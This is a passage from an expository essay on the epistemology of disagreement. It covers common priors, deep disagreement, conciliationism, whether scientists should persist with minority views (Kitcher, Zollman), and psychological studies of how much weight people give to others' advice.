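If ε and δ are both 0.1, this is about 1,000 multiplied by some constant. The number does not depend on how much either person knows. Working out what to say is harder, and Aaronson's method for people with limited computing power is still too slow to be practical.

Real conversations look very different from conversations between ideal reasoners with the same priors. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she puts it at 90%. Most of us would expect Bob to move to 10% or 15%. If they were ideal reasoners of this kind, Alice should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average.

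Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, report that similar results hold under much weaker conditions. For example, if people think there is only a small chance of insincerity or misunderstanding, their opinions can still differ only slightly. The assumption of common priors, however, makes a big difference. Cowen and Hanson suggest that most people assume in their priors that they reason better than others, but criticise everyone else for doing the same. They tentatively conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, often because people deceive themselves.

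### Can different priors both be rational?

The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Morris (1995) asks why economists let people have their own preferences but are reluctant to let them have their own probabilities, when the standard theory derives both separately for each person.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, defends common priors by asking where priors come from. Two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, and they put this down to different priors. Hanson proposes a condition called pre-rationality. Imagine that you had no prior yet, only opinions about how people acquire them, and then learned which priors you and everyone else had received. Your actual prior should match what you would then believe:

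q(E, given that the priors are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E)

Here q stands for your opinions before you learned anyone's prior, pᵢ is your own prior, and E is any claim.

Suppose one astronomer has a prior of 0.8 that the universe is finite and another has a prior of 0.3. Both attribute the difference to inherited temperament, and think they were just as likely to get each other's priors whatever the size of the universe. Then finding out who got which prior is no evidence about the universe, so the first astronomer should have had the same credence if the priors had been swapped. But pre-rationality requires a credence of 0.8 in one case and 0.3 in the other. To keep the prior of 0.8, the first astronomer has to believe that it tracks the size of the universe in a way that the colleague's does not, which is very hard to believe if both priors came from genes.

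Hanson's argument doesn't show that everyone must have the same prior. He allows people to disagree about where their priors came from, and some may think their upbringing made them better judges. A critic can also reject pre-rationality, because opinions about the origins of priors have origins of their own, and nobody can set aside all their assumptions at once. The argument is strongest when the difference in priors has a plainly arbitrary cause, such as a sister's sunnier temperament, and weakest for assumptions so basic that you would have to use them to assess any account of where they came from.

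### Fogelin on deep disagreement

*The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin 2005, first published in 1985) is about conflicts over basic assumptions. Fogelin points out that people in an argument normally share many beliefs and ways of settling disputes. If two baseball fans disagree about who hit more triples last year, they can look it up. If one of them asked why anyone should trust official record books at all, the other would be baffled and wouldn't answer.

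Fogelin takes this idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, which compares the propositions we exempt from doubt to the hinges on which a door turns. Fogelin calls a disagreement deep if it results from a clash between such background propositions. A deep disagreement need not be heated, and a dispute that continues because someone is stubborn is not deep.

One of Fogelin's examples is the dispute over affirmative action quotas. Opponents say quotas are unfair because they help some people who have never suffered from prejudice and burden others who have never gained from it. Supporters can accept that quotas have these effects and reply that the white majority wronged black people as a group, so the group has a claim against the majority. Even if the two sides agree about all the history and statistics, they disagree about whether groups can have moral claims or only individuals can.

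Fogelin doubts that discussing that question would help, because each answer belongs to a whole system of beliefs and habits that support one another. He concludes that argument is impossible in such cases, since it needs a shared background that the two sides lack. Wittgenstein imagines people who consult an oracle instead of a physicist. He writes that we could give them reasons to stop, but "at the end of reasons comes persuasion".

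Shared evidence can lead people who agreed to disagree. Suppose you and a neighbour both think there is an even chance of rain tomorrow, and an oracle predicts rain. Your neighbour thinks this prediction is nine times as likely if rain is coming as if it isn't, and moves to 0.9. You think the oracle is just as likely to predict rain either way, and stay at 0.5. You have both updated correctly by your own standards, and you now disagree about how likely rain is.

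### Is suspending judgement a resolution?

Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, replies that Fogelin overlooks one way to resolve a disagreement, which is for both sides to suspend judgement. Suppose you and a friend disagree about who won the 1955 World Series, and two equally trustworthy encyclopedias give different answers. Until you find out more, you should both suspend judgement. That resolves your disagreement, though not the question of who won. Feldman thinks the same holds for disagreement about whether groups have moral standing. Either the evidence as a whole favours one answer, which both sides should accept, or it doesn't, and both should suspend judgement. According to *Deep Disagreements and Rational Resolution* (2021), the equal weight view likewise implies that peers can rationally resolve their deep disagreements.

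Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, objects that Feldman offers the two sides only a consensus, whereas Fogelin was concerned with common ground. In Feldman's example, two fans who suspend judgement about the World Series still agree that something like the next day's newspaper would settle it, but people who do the same about the moral standing of groups may have no idea what would settle the question. Still, Feldman does address what each person should believe in the meantime.

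*Wittgenstein and Deep Disagreement*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets out a stronger argument from some followers of Wittgenstein. On their view, hinges make reasonable belief and doubt possible, so they cannot be reasonable or unreasonable themselves, and no reasoning can resolve a dispute over them. Feldman answers that if you have no argument for your framework over your opponent's, you should suspend judgement about both. This is implausible for the most basic hinges, because you can't investigate anything while suspending judgement about whether memory is ever reliable. But Fogelin's own examples are not that basic. People give reasons for and against the moral claims of groups, and some change their minds.

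Pritchard, in *Wittgensteinian hinge epistemology and deep disagreement*, accepts that we do not hold our most basic commitments for reasons but denies that this makes rival systems of belief impossible to compare. One reason for optimism is that the two sides always have a good deal in common. People who consult an oracle also want to know when to plant their crops, so they have a reason to care how often the oracle is right. *Concept-formation and deep disagreements in theoretical and practical reasoning* points out that if two people shared no background, it would be hard to say that they disagreed at all.

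### Would conciliation leave anyone with convictions?

If suspending judgement is the right response to so many disputes, conciliationists seem to have few opinions left. Your friends may be as thoughtful and well informed as you are and still hold a wide range of views on any political question. If you give all these views equal weight, you have to think each is probably wrong. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness. Simpson adds that political beliefs are part of people's identity, so giving them up because others disagree can look like yielding to social pressure. As Simpson acknowledges, this doesn't show that people who stand firm are more likely to be right.

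Elga answers that you seldom regard your political opponents as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. Under Elga's rule, Ann must set aside her reasoning about abortion and ask how likely Beth would be to get it right. But they have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether it is permissible to withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are central to ethics. Ann thinks Beth was wrong about most of these questions, and she may take that into account because it isn't part of her reasoning about abortion. It leads her to expect that Beth will be wrong about abortion too.

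Beth's disagreement could even make Ann more confident. Suppose Ann's credence that abortion is permissible is 0.7, and she expects Beth to get such questions wrong 80% of the time. Beth's denial is then four times as likely if abortion is permissible as if it is not, so Ann should raise her credence to about 0.9.

Elga argues that if Ann treated the whole cluster of questions as the disputed issue and set all of it aside, there would be no fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is. You can judge Jennifer Lopez after setting aside the tabloids, but not after setting aside your belief that the Earth exists. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics, but whether that makes someone a better judge of ethics is partly an ethical question. The equal weight view therefore has no definite implication for the cluster, and Ann need not suspend judgement.

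### May opposing camps ignore each other?

Beth can use the same argument against Ann. Simpson calls this "selective, self-serving dogmatism", because people would have to take small disagreements with their allies seriously but could ignore large ones with their opponents. Elga replies that everyone should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind. He adds that few people agree with their own camp about everything, so the equal weight view still requires far more deference than most people show.

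In *Epistemology of Disagreement and the Moral Non-Conformist*, Simpson and Sherman both object that having no opinion of Beth's reliability does not entitle Ann to ignore her. If Ann can't say how reliable Beth is, she can't say that Beth is the less reliable of the two. Sherman thinks Ann should ask what led Beth so far astray without misleading Ann as well. If Ann has no answer, she knows that one of them is badly mistaken and has no reason to think it is Beth.

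This objection assumes that Ann must change her mind unless she has independent reason to trust herself more than Beth, a rule that would also make her give way to the man in the foil hat. Elga can say instead that Ann needs to change her mind only as far as she has independent reason to trust Beth. But Ann does have some, because she can see whether Beth gets the biological facts right, describes other people's arguments fairly and admits her mistakes. Simpson similarly suggests that intelligence and thoughtfulness count in every subject. So Elga underestimates how much Ann can still use to judge Beth once she has set the cluster aside.

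The linked questions are also weaker evidence against Beth than Ann thinks. Beth's views on souls, infants and rights may all come from a single difference in outlook, though Ann counts them as several mistakes. And as with the two almanacs, a long run of disagreements counts against Beth only if Ann had better reason from the start to trust herself than to trust Beth. Otherwise it shows that one of them is a poor judge of ethics, but not which. Elga's argument explains well why people in opposing camps don't treat each other as peers, but it does not show that they are right not to.

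### Morality, religion and philosophy

In 2008, the philosopher Sarah McGrath argued that many of our controversial moral beliefs are not knowledge. She held that you don't know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to suspect that person of error than yourself. In moral disputes, it is hard to show that one person is the better judge. We can check a forecaster's record against the weather, but we have no comparable way to check someone's moral judgement without relying on our own. McGrath's argument does not threaten moral beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as that it is wrong to torture people for fun.

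Sherman is more worried about moral progress than about spinelessness. Most of us accept some moral principles that were once very unpopular, and we probably owe them to people who defied the majority. The equal weight view seems to imply that those people should have thought their principles were almost certainly wrong. Scientists can work on a theory they think is false, but people who are trying to do the right thing will find it harder to live by a moral principle they think is false. The problem is smaller for people whose principles are merely stricter than everyone else's. Someone who believes we should give all our spare income to charity can do so without doing anything that most people consider wrong.

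However, we judge these examples in hindsight. We remember the reformers who were right, but many people have held unpopular moral views that were wrong, and they would have done better to listen to the majority.

Alvin Plantinga defends religious believers who keep their beliefs despite disagreement. He argues that if Christianity is true, Christians probably have a source of knowledge that other people lack, so they need not accept that a well-informed atheist is as well placed to judge as they are. His argument is consistent, but it uses the disputed belief to discount the person who disputes it, which violates Independence. Followers of other religions could say the same about theirs. Simpson thinks a learned theist may discount an ignorant atheist, but not one who has carefully examined the same evidence and arguments.

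Elga's remarks about conversion raise a similar doubt. He says that after a spiritual revelation or a sudden loss of faith, you should severely discount your earlier opinions, because you now disagree with your former self about so much. A convert could therefore dismiss her earlier atheist views, and if she later lost her faith, she could dismiss her religious views for the same reason.

Philosophers have less excuse for discounting one another's views, since they mostly have similar training and standards of argument, but they still disagree. In a 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, about 59% of respondents accepted or leaned towards the view that free will is compatible with determinism. About 19% favoured the view that we have free will but that it is incompatible with determinism, and about 11% the view that we have no free will. On the existence of God, about 67%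 favoured atheism and 19% theism.

Peter van Inwagen's disagreement with David Lewis about free will was part of a cluster too. In a passage Simpson quotes, van Inwagen says they also disagreed about whether unrealised possibilities are physical objects and whether people are extended in time as well as space. By Elga's argument, van Inwagen could have counted these as Lewis's mistakes and trusted him less about free will. Yet he had a very high opinion of Lewis's ability. If that was his honest assessment, the equal weight view required him to become much less sure that free will is incompatible with determinism, however firmly he had believed it.

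## Should researchers hold on to minority views?

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, two government advisers disagreed in public. Johan Giesecke advised Sweden's public health agency, and Neil Ferguson led Imperial College London's COVID-19 team and advised the British government. Although they had much the same data, mainly from China and Italy, neither gave way on what share of infected people would die or whether strict measures would do much to reduce deaths in the long run.

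In *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025) argue that two reasonable standards conflict here. Conciliationists would say that both men should have become less confident, since they were about equally well qualified and at least one of them was wrong. But many philosophers of science would approve of their persistence, because a field whose members keep disagreeing is less likely to settle too early on a false theory.

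The members of a group can become more accurate on average while the group's combined estimate becomes less accurate. Suppose three people guess how many sweets are in a jar that holds 100. Their guesses are 70, 90 and 140, which are off by about 27 on average, but the mean of the guesses is exactly right. After a discussion, they change their guesses to 85, 90 and 95. The guesses are now off by 10 on average, but their mean has fallen to 90. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar pattern in experiments. People who exchanged estimates were more likely to improve or stay the same than to get worse, and this was usually true even when the group's estimate got worse.

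Cocchiaro and Trpin think the right response to disagreement depends partly on whether the parties can expect more evidence. If two friends glimpse a distant car and disagree about whether it was a Jeep or a Land Rover, they will learn nothing more, so both should become less confident. If two teams disagree about what causes a rare disease, it may be better for each to follow its own line of research until there is enough evidence to settle the question.

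The distinction is more useful for deciding what to do next than for deciding what to believe now. If the friends could walk over and read the badge on the car, they would have a reason to do so, but no reason to be more confident in their answers before they read it.

### Ten chemists and two methods

The division of cognitive labour is the way a community spreads its members across rival theories and methods. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. Everyone agrees that a chemist is more likely to succeed with crystallography, so everyone uses it. But only model-building would have worked, so they have not found the structure.

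In one version of Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds when n people work on it is:

chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly extra workers help. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the community's chance of success is the sum of the two methods' chances.

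Suppose there are ten chemists, p is 0.6 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building, and k is 0.3 for both. If all ten use crystallography, they have a 57% chance of finding the structure. The tenth chemist adds only about one percentage point, whereas a single chemist building models would have nearly an 8% chance of success. The best division is six on crystallography and four on model-building, which raises the community's chance to 71%.

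Kitcher then supposes that the chemists care only about winning a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to get it. With all ten on crystallography, each has a 5.7% chance of the prize. One who switches to model-building has a 7.8% chance, so someone will switch. A second chemist also gains by switching, but a third would not. Competing for the prize therefore brings the community most of the way to the best division, with eight on crystallography, two on model-building and a 68% chance of success.

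This can fail when a method needs several people before it has any real chance of success, because nobody gains by being the first to switch. A large community can then remain stuck on one method. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can help, because a director who changes methods takes a whole team along.

The ten chemists can agree on everything, including that crystallography is twice as promising as the other method, and still do better by splitting up between the two. Kitcher's model therefore gives a community a reason to diversify its research but not its beliefs.

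### When good communication spreads bad luck

Kitcher's chemists know how promising each method is. Zollman (2007) used computer simulations, based on a model by two economists, to study researchers who have to find this out by trying the options. Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain the model with doctors choosing between two drugs. The doctors know that the old drug cures 50% of patients. The new one cures 50.1%, but as far as they know it might instead cure 49.9%. The simulation proceeds in rounds:

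1. Each doctor begins with a random credence that the new drug is better.
2. Each gives 1,000 patients whichever drug they currently think is better.
3. Each sees their own results and those of the doctors they are in contact with.
4. Each updates on all these results by Bayes's rule, and the next round begins.

The doctors learn nothing from using the old drug, since they already know its cure rate. If everyone's credence in the new drug falls below 0.5, nobody prescribes it any more, and the community never discovers its mistake.

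In about one batch in ten, the new drug will cure 480 or fewer of the 1,000 patients. A result of 480 lowers a doctor's credence that the new drug is better from 0.53 to 0.49. If every doctor sees every result, a few unlucky batches can lead them all to abandon the drug at once. If the doctors form a ring and each hears only from two neighbours, few of them get the bad news at first, and the others keep testing the drug. Zollman found that communities could be more reliable when their members knew less about one another's results, although they took longer to reach the right answer.

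Rosenstock and colleagues found that the ring's advantage, which they call the Zollman effect, depends heavily on the model's settings. With ten doctors, the ring was less than two percentage points more reliable when the new drug cured 51% of patients, and no more reliable when it cured 52.5% or more. With 100 doctors and the original cure rates, the ring always found the better drug and the fully connected community found it 99.12% of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the connected community took 20, so few people would think the improvement worth the wait.

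The effect is largest when the options are nearly equal, the community is small and each batch of data is small. Good evidence is scarce under these conditions, so it would be odd to advise researchers to share less of it. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest better remedies, such as requiring more data before anyone abandons a theory, or having some researchers keep testing the option that looks worse. Stubbornness can also help, but not when communication is poor. In a later version of the model, researchers who started with very firm opinions did best when everyone saw all the results, while those connected in a ring often still disagreed after 10,000 rounds.

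Frey and Šešelja (2020), in *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, altered several of Zollman's simplifying assumptions and found that the effect of connectedness varied greatly with the context. In *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (2026), more communication helped on average but led to polarised and inaccurate beliefs when people communicated mainly with like-minded people. Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, argues that until a highly simplified model is tested further, it shows only that something could happen, not under what conditions it would. The Zollman effect is therefore a reason to watch for premature agreement, but a weak reason to limit communication between scientists.

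### Drifting continents and stomach ulcers

Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents move seemed to be in serious trouble in the 1920s and 1930s, because geophysicists had apparently shown that it required impossibly large forces. A few geologists kept developing the theory anyway, most notably Alexander du Toit, who published *Our Wandering Continents* in 1937. In the 1960s, geologists came to accept that continents move.

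Kitcher thinks it was better for geology that a few people persisted, even if du Toit was irrational to do so. It is hard to say how much du Toit hastened the acceptance of continental drift, since much of the evidence that eventually persuaded geologists came from surveys of the ocean floor. But he kept a correct theory in circulation when most of his colleagues had given it up.

The history of stomach ulcers shows persistence doing harm. From the 1870s, doctors had two explanations for ulcers, bacteria and excess acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living in the stomach, and concluded that earlier sightings had been contamination. Most researchers then abandoned the bacterial theory. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly.

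In 1984, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall published evidence of bacteria in the stomachs of ulcer patients, but most specialists kept to the established view. Marshall was so frustrated that he drank a solution of the bacteria, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics. The profession changed its mind only after other researchers had replicated the pair's work.

The community gave up the bacterial theory too quickly after one widely read study, much as Zollman's doctors give up a good drug, and was then too slow to take it up again. The second mistake did harm partly because most researchers were holding out against the theory, which left few to work on it. When Joseph Priestley went on defending the phlogiston theory of burning after nearly every other chemist had abandoned it, chemistry lost the efforts of only a handful of people, a small loss worth accepting to make sure that a theory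 really has failed.

### Working on a theory without believing it

In these models, a community benefits from what its members work on. This suggests a way to reconcile the two standards. Researchers could let their peers' opinions affect their credences and still accept a minority theory as a working assumption. They could then do research that applies or extends the theory, and defend it against objections. Some conciliationists already treat conciliationism this way.

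Kitcher doubts that separating belief from pursuit removes the conflict. He argues that someone who wants true beliefs should normally pursue the better-supported theory as well as believe it, because work on a theory that is probably false is likely to lead to more false beliefs. Pursuing the less likely theory begins to look rational only when we think of the researcher as one member of a community. But scientists are members of communities, so this objection is weaker than it seems. Unsuccessful work can also produce true beliefs, as when a chemist spends a year establishing that model-building does not work.

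*The Mix Matters*, by Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, tests the proposal more directly than Zollman's model, in which doctors share their data but not their opinions and so do not conciliate. It simulates groups of 3 to 12 researchers who share all their data about two options, which succeed 50% and 50.1% of the time. In some groups, the members also average their credences after every round, while in others they ignore one another's credences.

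When everyone tests only the option they think is better, the groups that average their views do significantly worse than the steadfast ones. Their members always agree, so they all test the same option, and misleading early results can leave them stuck on the wrong one. But when each member has a 0.5% chance in each round of testing the other option, this exploration replaces the variety that averaging removes, and the groups that average do as well as the steadfast ones.

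Making researchers slower to switch options is a less complete remedy. If they switch only after the other option has looked better for 10 rounds, steadfast groups keep an advantage. If they wait 50 rounds, a steadfast group of ten finds the better option 95.7% of the time and a conciliatory group of ten 93.1%.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to conciliation. The simulated researchers see the same data and never miscalculate, so they disagree only because they started with different opinions. The main reason to conciliate is that a colleague's disagreement may be a sign that someone has made a mistake, and in the simulation it never is. The simulation therefore leaves out most of the benefit of conciliation to the members while including its harm to the group.

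### Can people work hard on what they think is improbable?

Real researchers need a motive to explore, unlike simulated ones, which explore whenever they are programmed to. Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt use a dispute in palaeontology to argue that holding on to a belief leads scientists to look for new evidence and examine the existing evidence more closely. Justin and colleagues reply that looking for evidence is a kind of inquiry, which a scientist can do while suspending judgement. That is true, but it doesn't show that scientists who suspend judgement would look as hard as those who hold on to their beliefs.

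People often work hard on long shots. Most drugs that enter clinical trials fail, and the researchers who test them know this. The chemist who switches to model-building has a good reason to switch even if it will probably fail, because fewer people are working on it. Conciliating may not even make a project look like a long shot. If two teams have credences of 0.9 and 0.1 in a hypothesis and both move to 0.5, each still has an excellent reason to continue.

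The harder case is a lone dissenter who should have very low credence in their view after taking everyone else's opinion into account. Exploring in one round out of 200 is a much smaller sacrifice than spending a career on an unpopular theory, as du Toit did. Some equipment is too expensive for speculative projects, and doctors may not be able to justify giving patients a treatment they think is inferior. Without funding or much hope of recognition, perhaps only overconfident people will persist, and a community could then benefit from their overconfidence.

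Separating belief from pursuit matters most when scientists give advice. Cocchiaro and Trpin suggest that Giesecke and Ferguson's persistence may have encouraged different lines of research and helped test two public health strategies. They also cite research finding that the human toll in Sweden would have been significantly lower under stricter measures. A government that asks how deadly a disease is needs the adviser's best estimate, which should reflect what the adviser ought to have learned from colleagues who disagree. Giesecke could have kept gathering evidence for his own view while telling the Swedish authorities that Ferguson might well be right.

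## How do people in fact respond to disagreement?

Giesecke and Ferguson were unusual mainly in how publicly they stood firm. When psychologists show people somebody else's answer to a question, people on average move towards it, but less than they should if they want to be accurate.

Psychologists call their standard experiment the judge-advisor system. One person, the judge, makes a numerical estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and then gives a final one. The experimenters calculate:

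weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

The weight of advice measures how far a judge moves from their first estimate towards an adviser's. A judge who ignores the advice scores 0, one who adopts it completely scores 1, and one who meets the adviser halfway scores 0.5. One sample question in Yaniv's *Receiving Other People's Advice* (2004) is what year the Suez Canal opened. Suppose the judge says 1905, the adviser says 1830, and the judge settles on 1885. The judge has moved 20 of the 75 years between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is about 0.27. The canal opened in 1869, so the judge's error has fallen from 36 years to 16. Meeting the adviser halfway would have reduced it to less than two years.

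### How much weight people give advice

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, called the tendency to favour one's own estimate "egocentric discounting". Their participants could tell good advice from poor advice but discounted both.

In the first of Yaniv's 2004 studies, 30 undergraduates estimated the dates of 15 historical events. They then saw a randomly chosen estimate from another student for each event and gave a final answer. They earned a small bonus for each answer that was more accurate than average. The advisers were slightly more accurate than the participants, with an average error of about 50 years compared with 56. Yet the participants gave the advice an average weight of only 0.27, and 28 of the 30 gave it less than half the weight on average. Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best weights would have averaged 0.44.

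Considering a second opinion at all helped the students much more than giving it exactly the right weight would have. Even their limited use of advice cut their average error from 56 years to 45. Adding 0.17 to the weight they gave it on every question would have reduced the error by only another 3 to 6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The more accurate half of the students gave advice a weight of 0.20, and the less accurate half gave it 0.33. The difference is in the right direction but seems too small. The less accurate students were wrong by 66 years on average, so they would probably have done better to trust their advisers more than themselves.

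In a second study, the better-informed students gave an adviser's date a weight of 0.33 when it was close to their own but only 0.17 when it was distant. Elga's rule allows you to discount an absurd answer, such as a $450 share of a restaurant bill. But if the adviser's date isn't absurd, a gap of 90 years is as much a sign that your own date is badly wrong as that the adviser's is.

Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people and found that participants gave advice an average weight of 0.39. The true figure may be lower, since studies that found low weights seem to be missing from the literature. Participants gave a weight of 0.48 to advisers they had reason to think were good. They gave about the same weight to advisers who seemed poor (0.32) as to those they knew nothing special about (0.37).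 Age, gender and how individualistic the participants' culture was made no measurable difference.

### Choosing instead of averaging

In 2009, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found that many people choose one of the two estimates rather than combining them, so an average weight of 0.39 need not mean that most people move about two fifths of the way towards the advice. A graph of the weights has peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1. In Yaniv's first study, 58% of the weights were 0.3 or lower, 22% were 0.7 or higher, and only 20% were in between.

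Choosing one estimate wastes information when the two fall on opposite sides of the truth. The judge's 1905 was 36 years too late and the adviser's 1830 was 39 years too early, so choosing either leaves a large error, while averaging them almost cancels the errors out. If the adviser had said 1889, both estimates would have been too late, by 36 and 20 years. Their average, 1897, would have been 28 years too late, which is also the average error from choosing between them at random. Unless you can reliably tell which estimate is better, averaging therefore helps a great deal in some cases and does no worse on average in the others.

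People make even less use of a group's opinions. According to Yaniv et al. (2012), judges give other people's opinions about the same total weight whether they see two, four or eight of them. If judges weighted every opinion equally, including their own, the others' share would rise from two thirds with two opinions to eight ninths with eight.

### Why people favour their own estimates

Yaniv proposes that people discount advice because they know their own reasons but not their adviser's. This would explain why knowledgeable people give advice less weight, since they can recall more reasons for their own answer. Other possible explanations are that people think they are better judges than their advisers, or that they start from their own estimate and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring.

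In *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, Schultze and Chen (2025) used a task that helps separate these explanations. They asked 83 German students to estimate the annual rainfall of 72 Asian cities. For each city, the student saw zero to five measurements, and a simulated adviser had zero to five different, equally precise ones. The students knew how many measurements the adviser had and that it used them as an average participant would.

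When the students and the adviser had the same number of measurements, the right weight for the advice was 0.5, and the students gave it 0.44. This gives Yaniv some support, since people discounted advice less than usual when they knew what it was based on. But when the students had no measurements and the adviser had at least one, they should have adopted the advice completely, yet they gave it a weight of only 0.89. In those cases they had no reasons of their own to recall, and they could hardly have thought a blind guess was better than a measurement.

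Anchoring fits this result better. It may also explain why students gave a weight of 0.08 to advice they knew was a random number, since even a useless number can influence an estimate. However, a few careless participants could also have produced these small departures from 1 and 0. Anchoring is also a weaker explanation of why so many people don't adjust their estimates at all.

Yaniv doubts that a belief in one's own superiority is the main reason people discount advice, because they give advice more weight when they know less or when the advice is better. But that shows only that people don't discount all advice equally. Someone can overrate their own judgement and still notice when they know very little.

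*Decision-making for a social world*, a post on the Cognition and Culture website, offers an evolutionary explanation. It may be safer to favour your own beliefs because other people may try to mislead you, while your own mind normally works in your interest. The simulated adviser in the rainfall task had no motive to mislead anyone, so the explanation applies there only if this caution has become a general habit.

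Culture may affect how people combine estimates. In a second rainfall study, 142 Chinese students gave advice a weight of 0.44 and 149 German students gave it 0.37. The Chinese students most often averaged their own estimate with the advice, while the German students most often ignored the advice.

### What people conclude about someone who disagrees

In these experiments, judges know almost nothing about their advisers. In ordinary disputes, people also form an opinion of the other person, and the disagreement itself can affect that opinion. Psychologists use the term naive realism for the assumption that you see things as they really are. People who assume this expect any informed and reasonable person to agree with them, and tend to think that those who don't are ignorant, irrational or biased.

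Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, surveyed 3,367 people about disagreement among scientists. Astrophysicists in the sample answered questions about cosmic rays, and everyone else about climate change. The table gives the average answers to three questions. The first two used a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree), and the third used a scale from 0 (not important) to 4 (very important).

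| Group | I sometimes lose confidence when equally well-informed people disagree with me | I usually wonder whether an expert who rejects the dominant view is well informed | Political ideology is an important cause of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 astrophysicists | 4.5 | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| 457 climate scientists | 3.6 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 200 climate policy experts | 3.2 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| 697 undergraduates | 3.5 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
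| 1,914 university alumni | 2.9 | 4.8 | 3.3 |

Only the astrophysicists tended to agree that disagreement makes them less confident. The climate scientists' doubts about dissenters may be reasonable, since many people who dispute climate science in the media are not experts on it, and conciliationism does not require anyone to treat them as peers. But this doesn't explain the first column, because that question was about equally well-informed people. Respondents may have found it hard to imagine such a person rejecting their view of the climate. The answers are also self-reports.

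Philosophers often use permissivism to defend holding firm. In the survey, however, people who thought that equally informed experts could reasonably reach different conclusions were slightly more likely to say that disagreement makes them less confident. Perhaps people find it easier to take an opponent seriously when they think the opponent may be reasonable.

### Can people recognise their peers?

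King argued that true peers are rare. Betts (2023), in *Epistemic Peers, Disagreement, and Biased Judgment*, argues that even if you met one, you could not be confident of recognising them in a dispute about a belief you cherish. We make biased judgements about our own and other people's abilities, and we can't detect these biases by introspection. In the halo effect, for example, a good impression of one quality improves our opinion of a person's other qualities. A track record doesn't remove the problem if confirmation bias affects how you read it. Danny, for instance, might remember Janice's mistakes in mathematics better than his own.

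Betts concludes that people should look outside the literature on peer disagreement for advice about real disputes. This goes too far if we know the direction of the bias. If you know that people tend to underrate those who disagree with them, for example, you have a reason to rate your opponent more highly than you are inclined to, though you would have to guess how much more highly.

Without feedback, people can also trust the wrong advisers. If you never learn the right answers, you may have to judge advisers mainly by how often they agree with you, and someone who shares your mistakes will then seem reliable. *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation* (2021) reports that when people's errors are correlated, feedback changes how much they trust advisers in predictable ways. Ann has no answer sheet for ethics, so she could easily come to trust her political allies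 because they agree with her. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers may also lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

### What changes people's minds in an argument?

People in real disputes usually exchange reasons as well as conclusions. On Change My View, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and award a badge to anyone who changes their mind. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, studied 3,051 of these posts. They used language models to label the strategies in the replies, then estimated how each strategy was related to winning a badge.

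Replies that conceded a point or offered a compromise were more likely to succeed (coefficient +0.86), as were those that showed empathy (+0.39). Replies were less likely to succeed if they used logic and evidence (−0.16), challenged the poster's assumptions (−0.37) or changed the subject (−0.48). Freeborn and colleagues suggest that a concession establishes common ground, which makes people more willing to consider evidence they would otherwise dismiss. It may also be harder to regard someone as ignorant or biased after they grant that you are partly right.

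The study cannot show that concessions change people's minds, because someone who already half agrees with a poster has more to concede and a smaller change to ask for. The result for logic and evidence is small, and the label did not separate good arguments from bad ones. The forum's posters also volunteered to have their minds changed, unlike most people in an argument. A badge shows that a reply persuaded the poster, but not that the poster's new opinion was more accurate.

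### From dates to moral disputes

Yaniv knew when the events had happened, so he could tell that his students gave advice too little weight. Nobody can check in the same way whether people who move halfway toward a peer's view on abortion or free will end up closer to the truth. The experiments support giving peers more weight on questions such as dates and rainfall, but they can't establish the right weight where there is no answer to check against.

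These experiments give you a reason to distrust the feeling that your own opinion deserves extra weight. If people favour their own estimates even when they know that the other side has equally good evidence, you would probably have that feeling about your opinion on abortion whether or not it deserved extra weight. But a defender of the total evidence view relies on the original evidence rather than the feeling, and students guessing the date of a canal have very little of that evidence. In Yaniv's third study, students gave more weight to advice that pointed towards the true date than to advice that pointed away from it. They were apparently using what they already knew to assess the advice, as Kelly thinks people should.

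The weight of advice measures how far people move their estimates, whereas conciliationists recommend a change in credence. If you keep $43 as your best guess but your credence in it falls from 0.95 to 0.5, your weight of advice is 0, even though you have done what the equal weight view requires. In the first rainfall study, seeing advice made students more confident in their estimates, by an average of 0.74 points on a seven-point scale. Gaining confidence is reasonable when two imperfect estimates are better than one, but it would be a strange response to a friend who insists that your share of the bill is $45.

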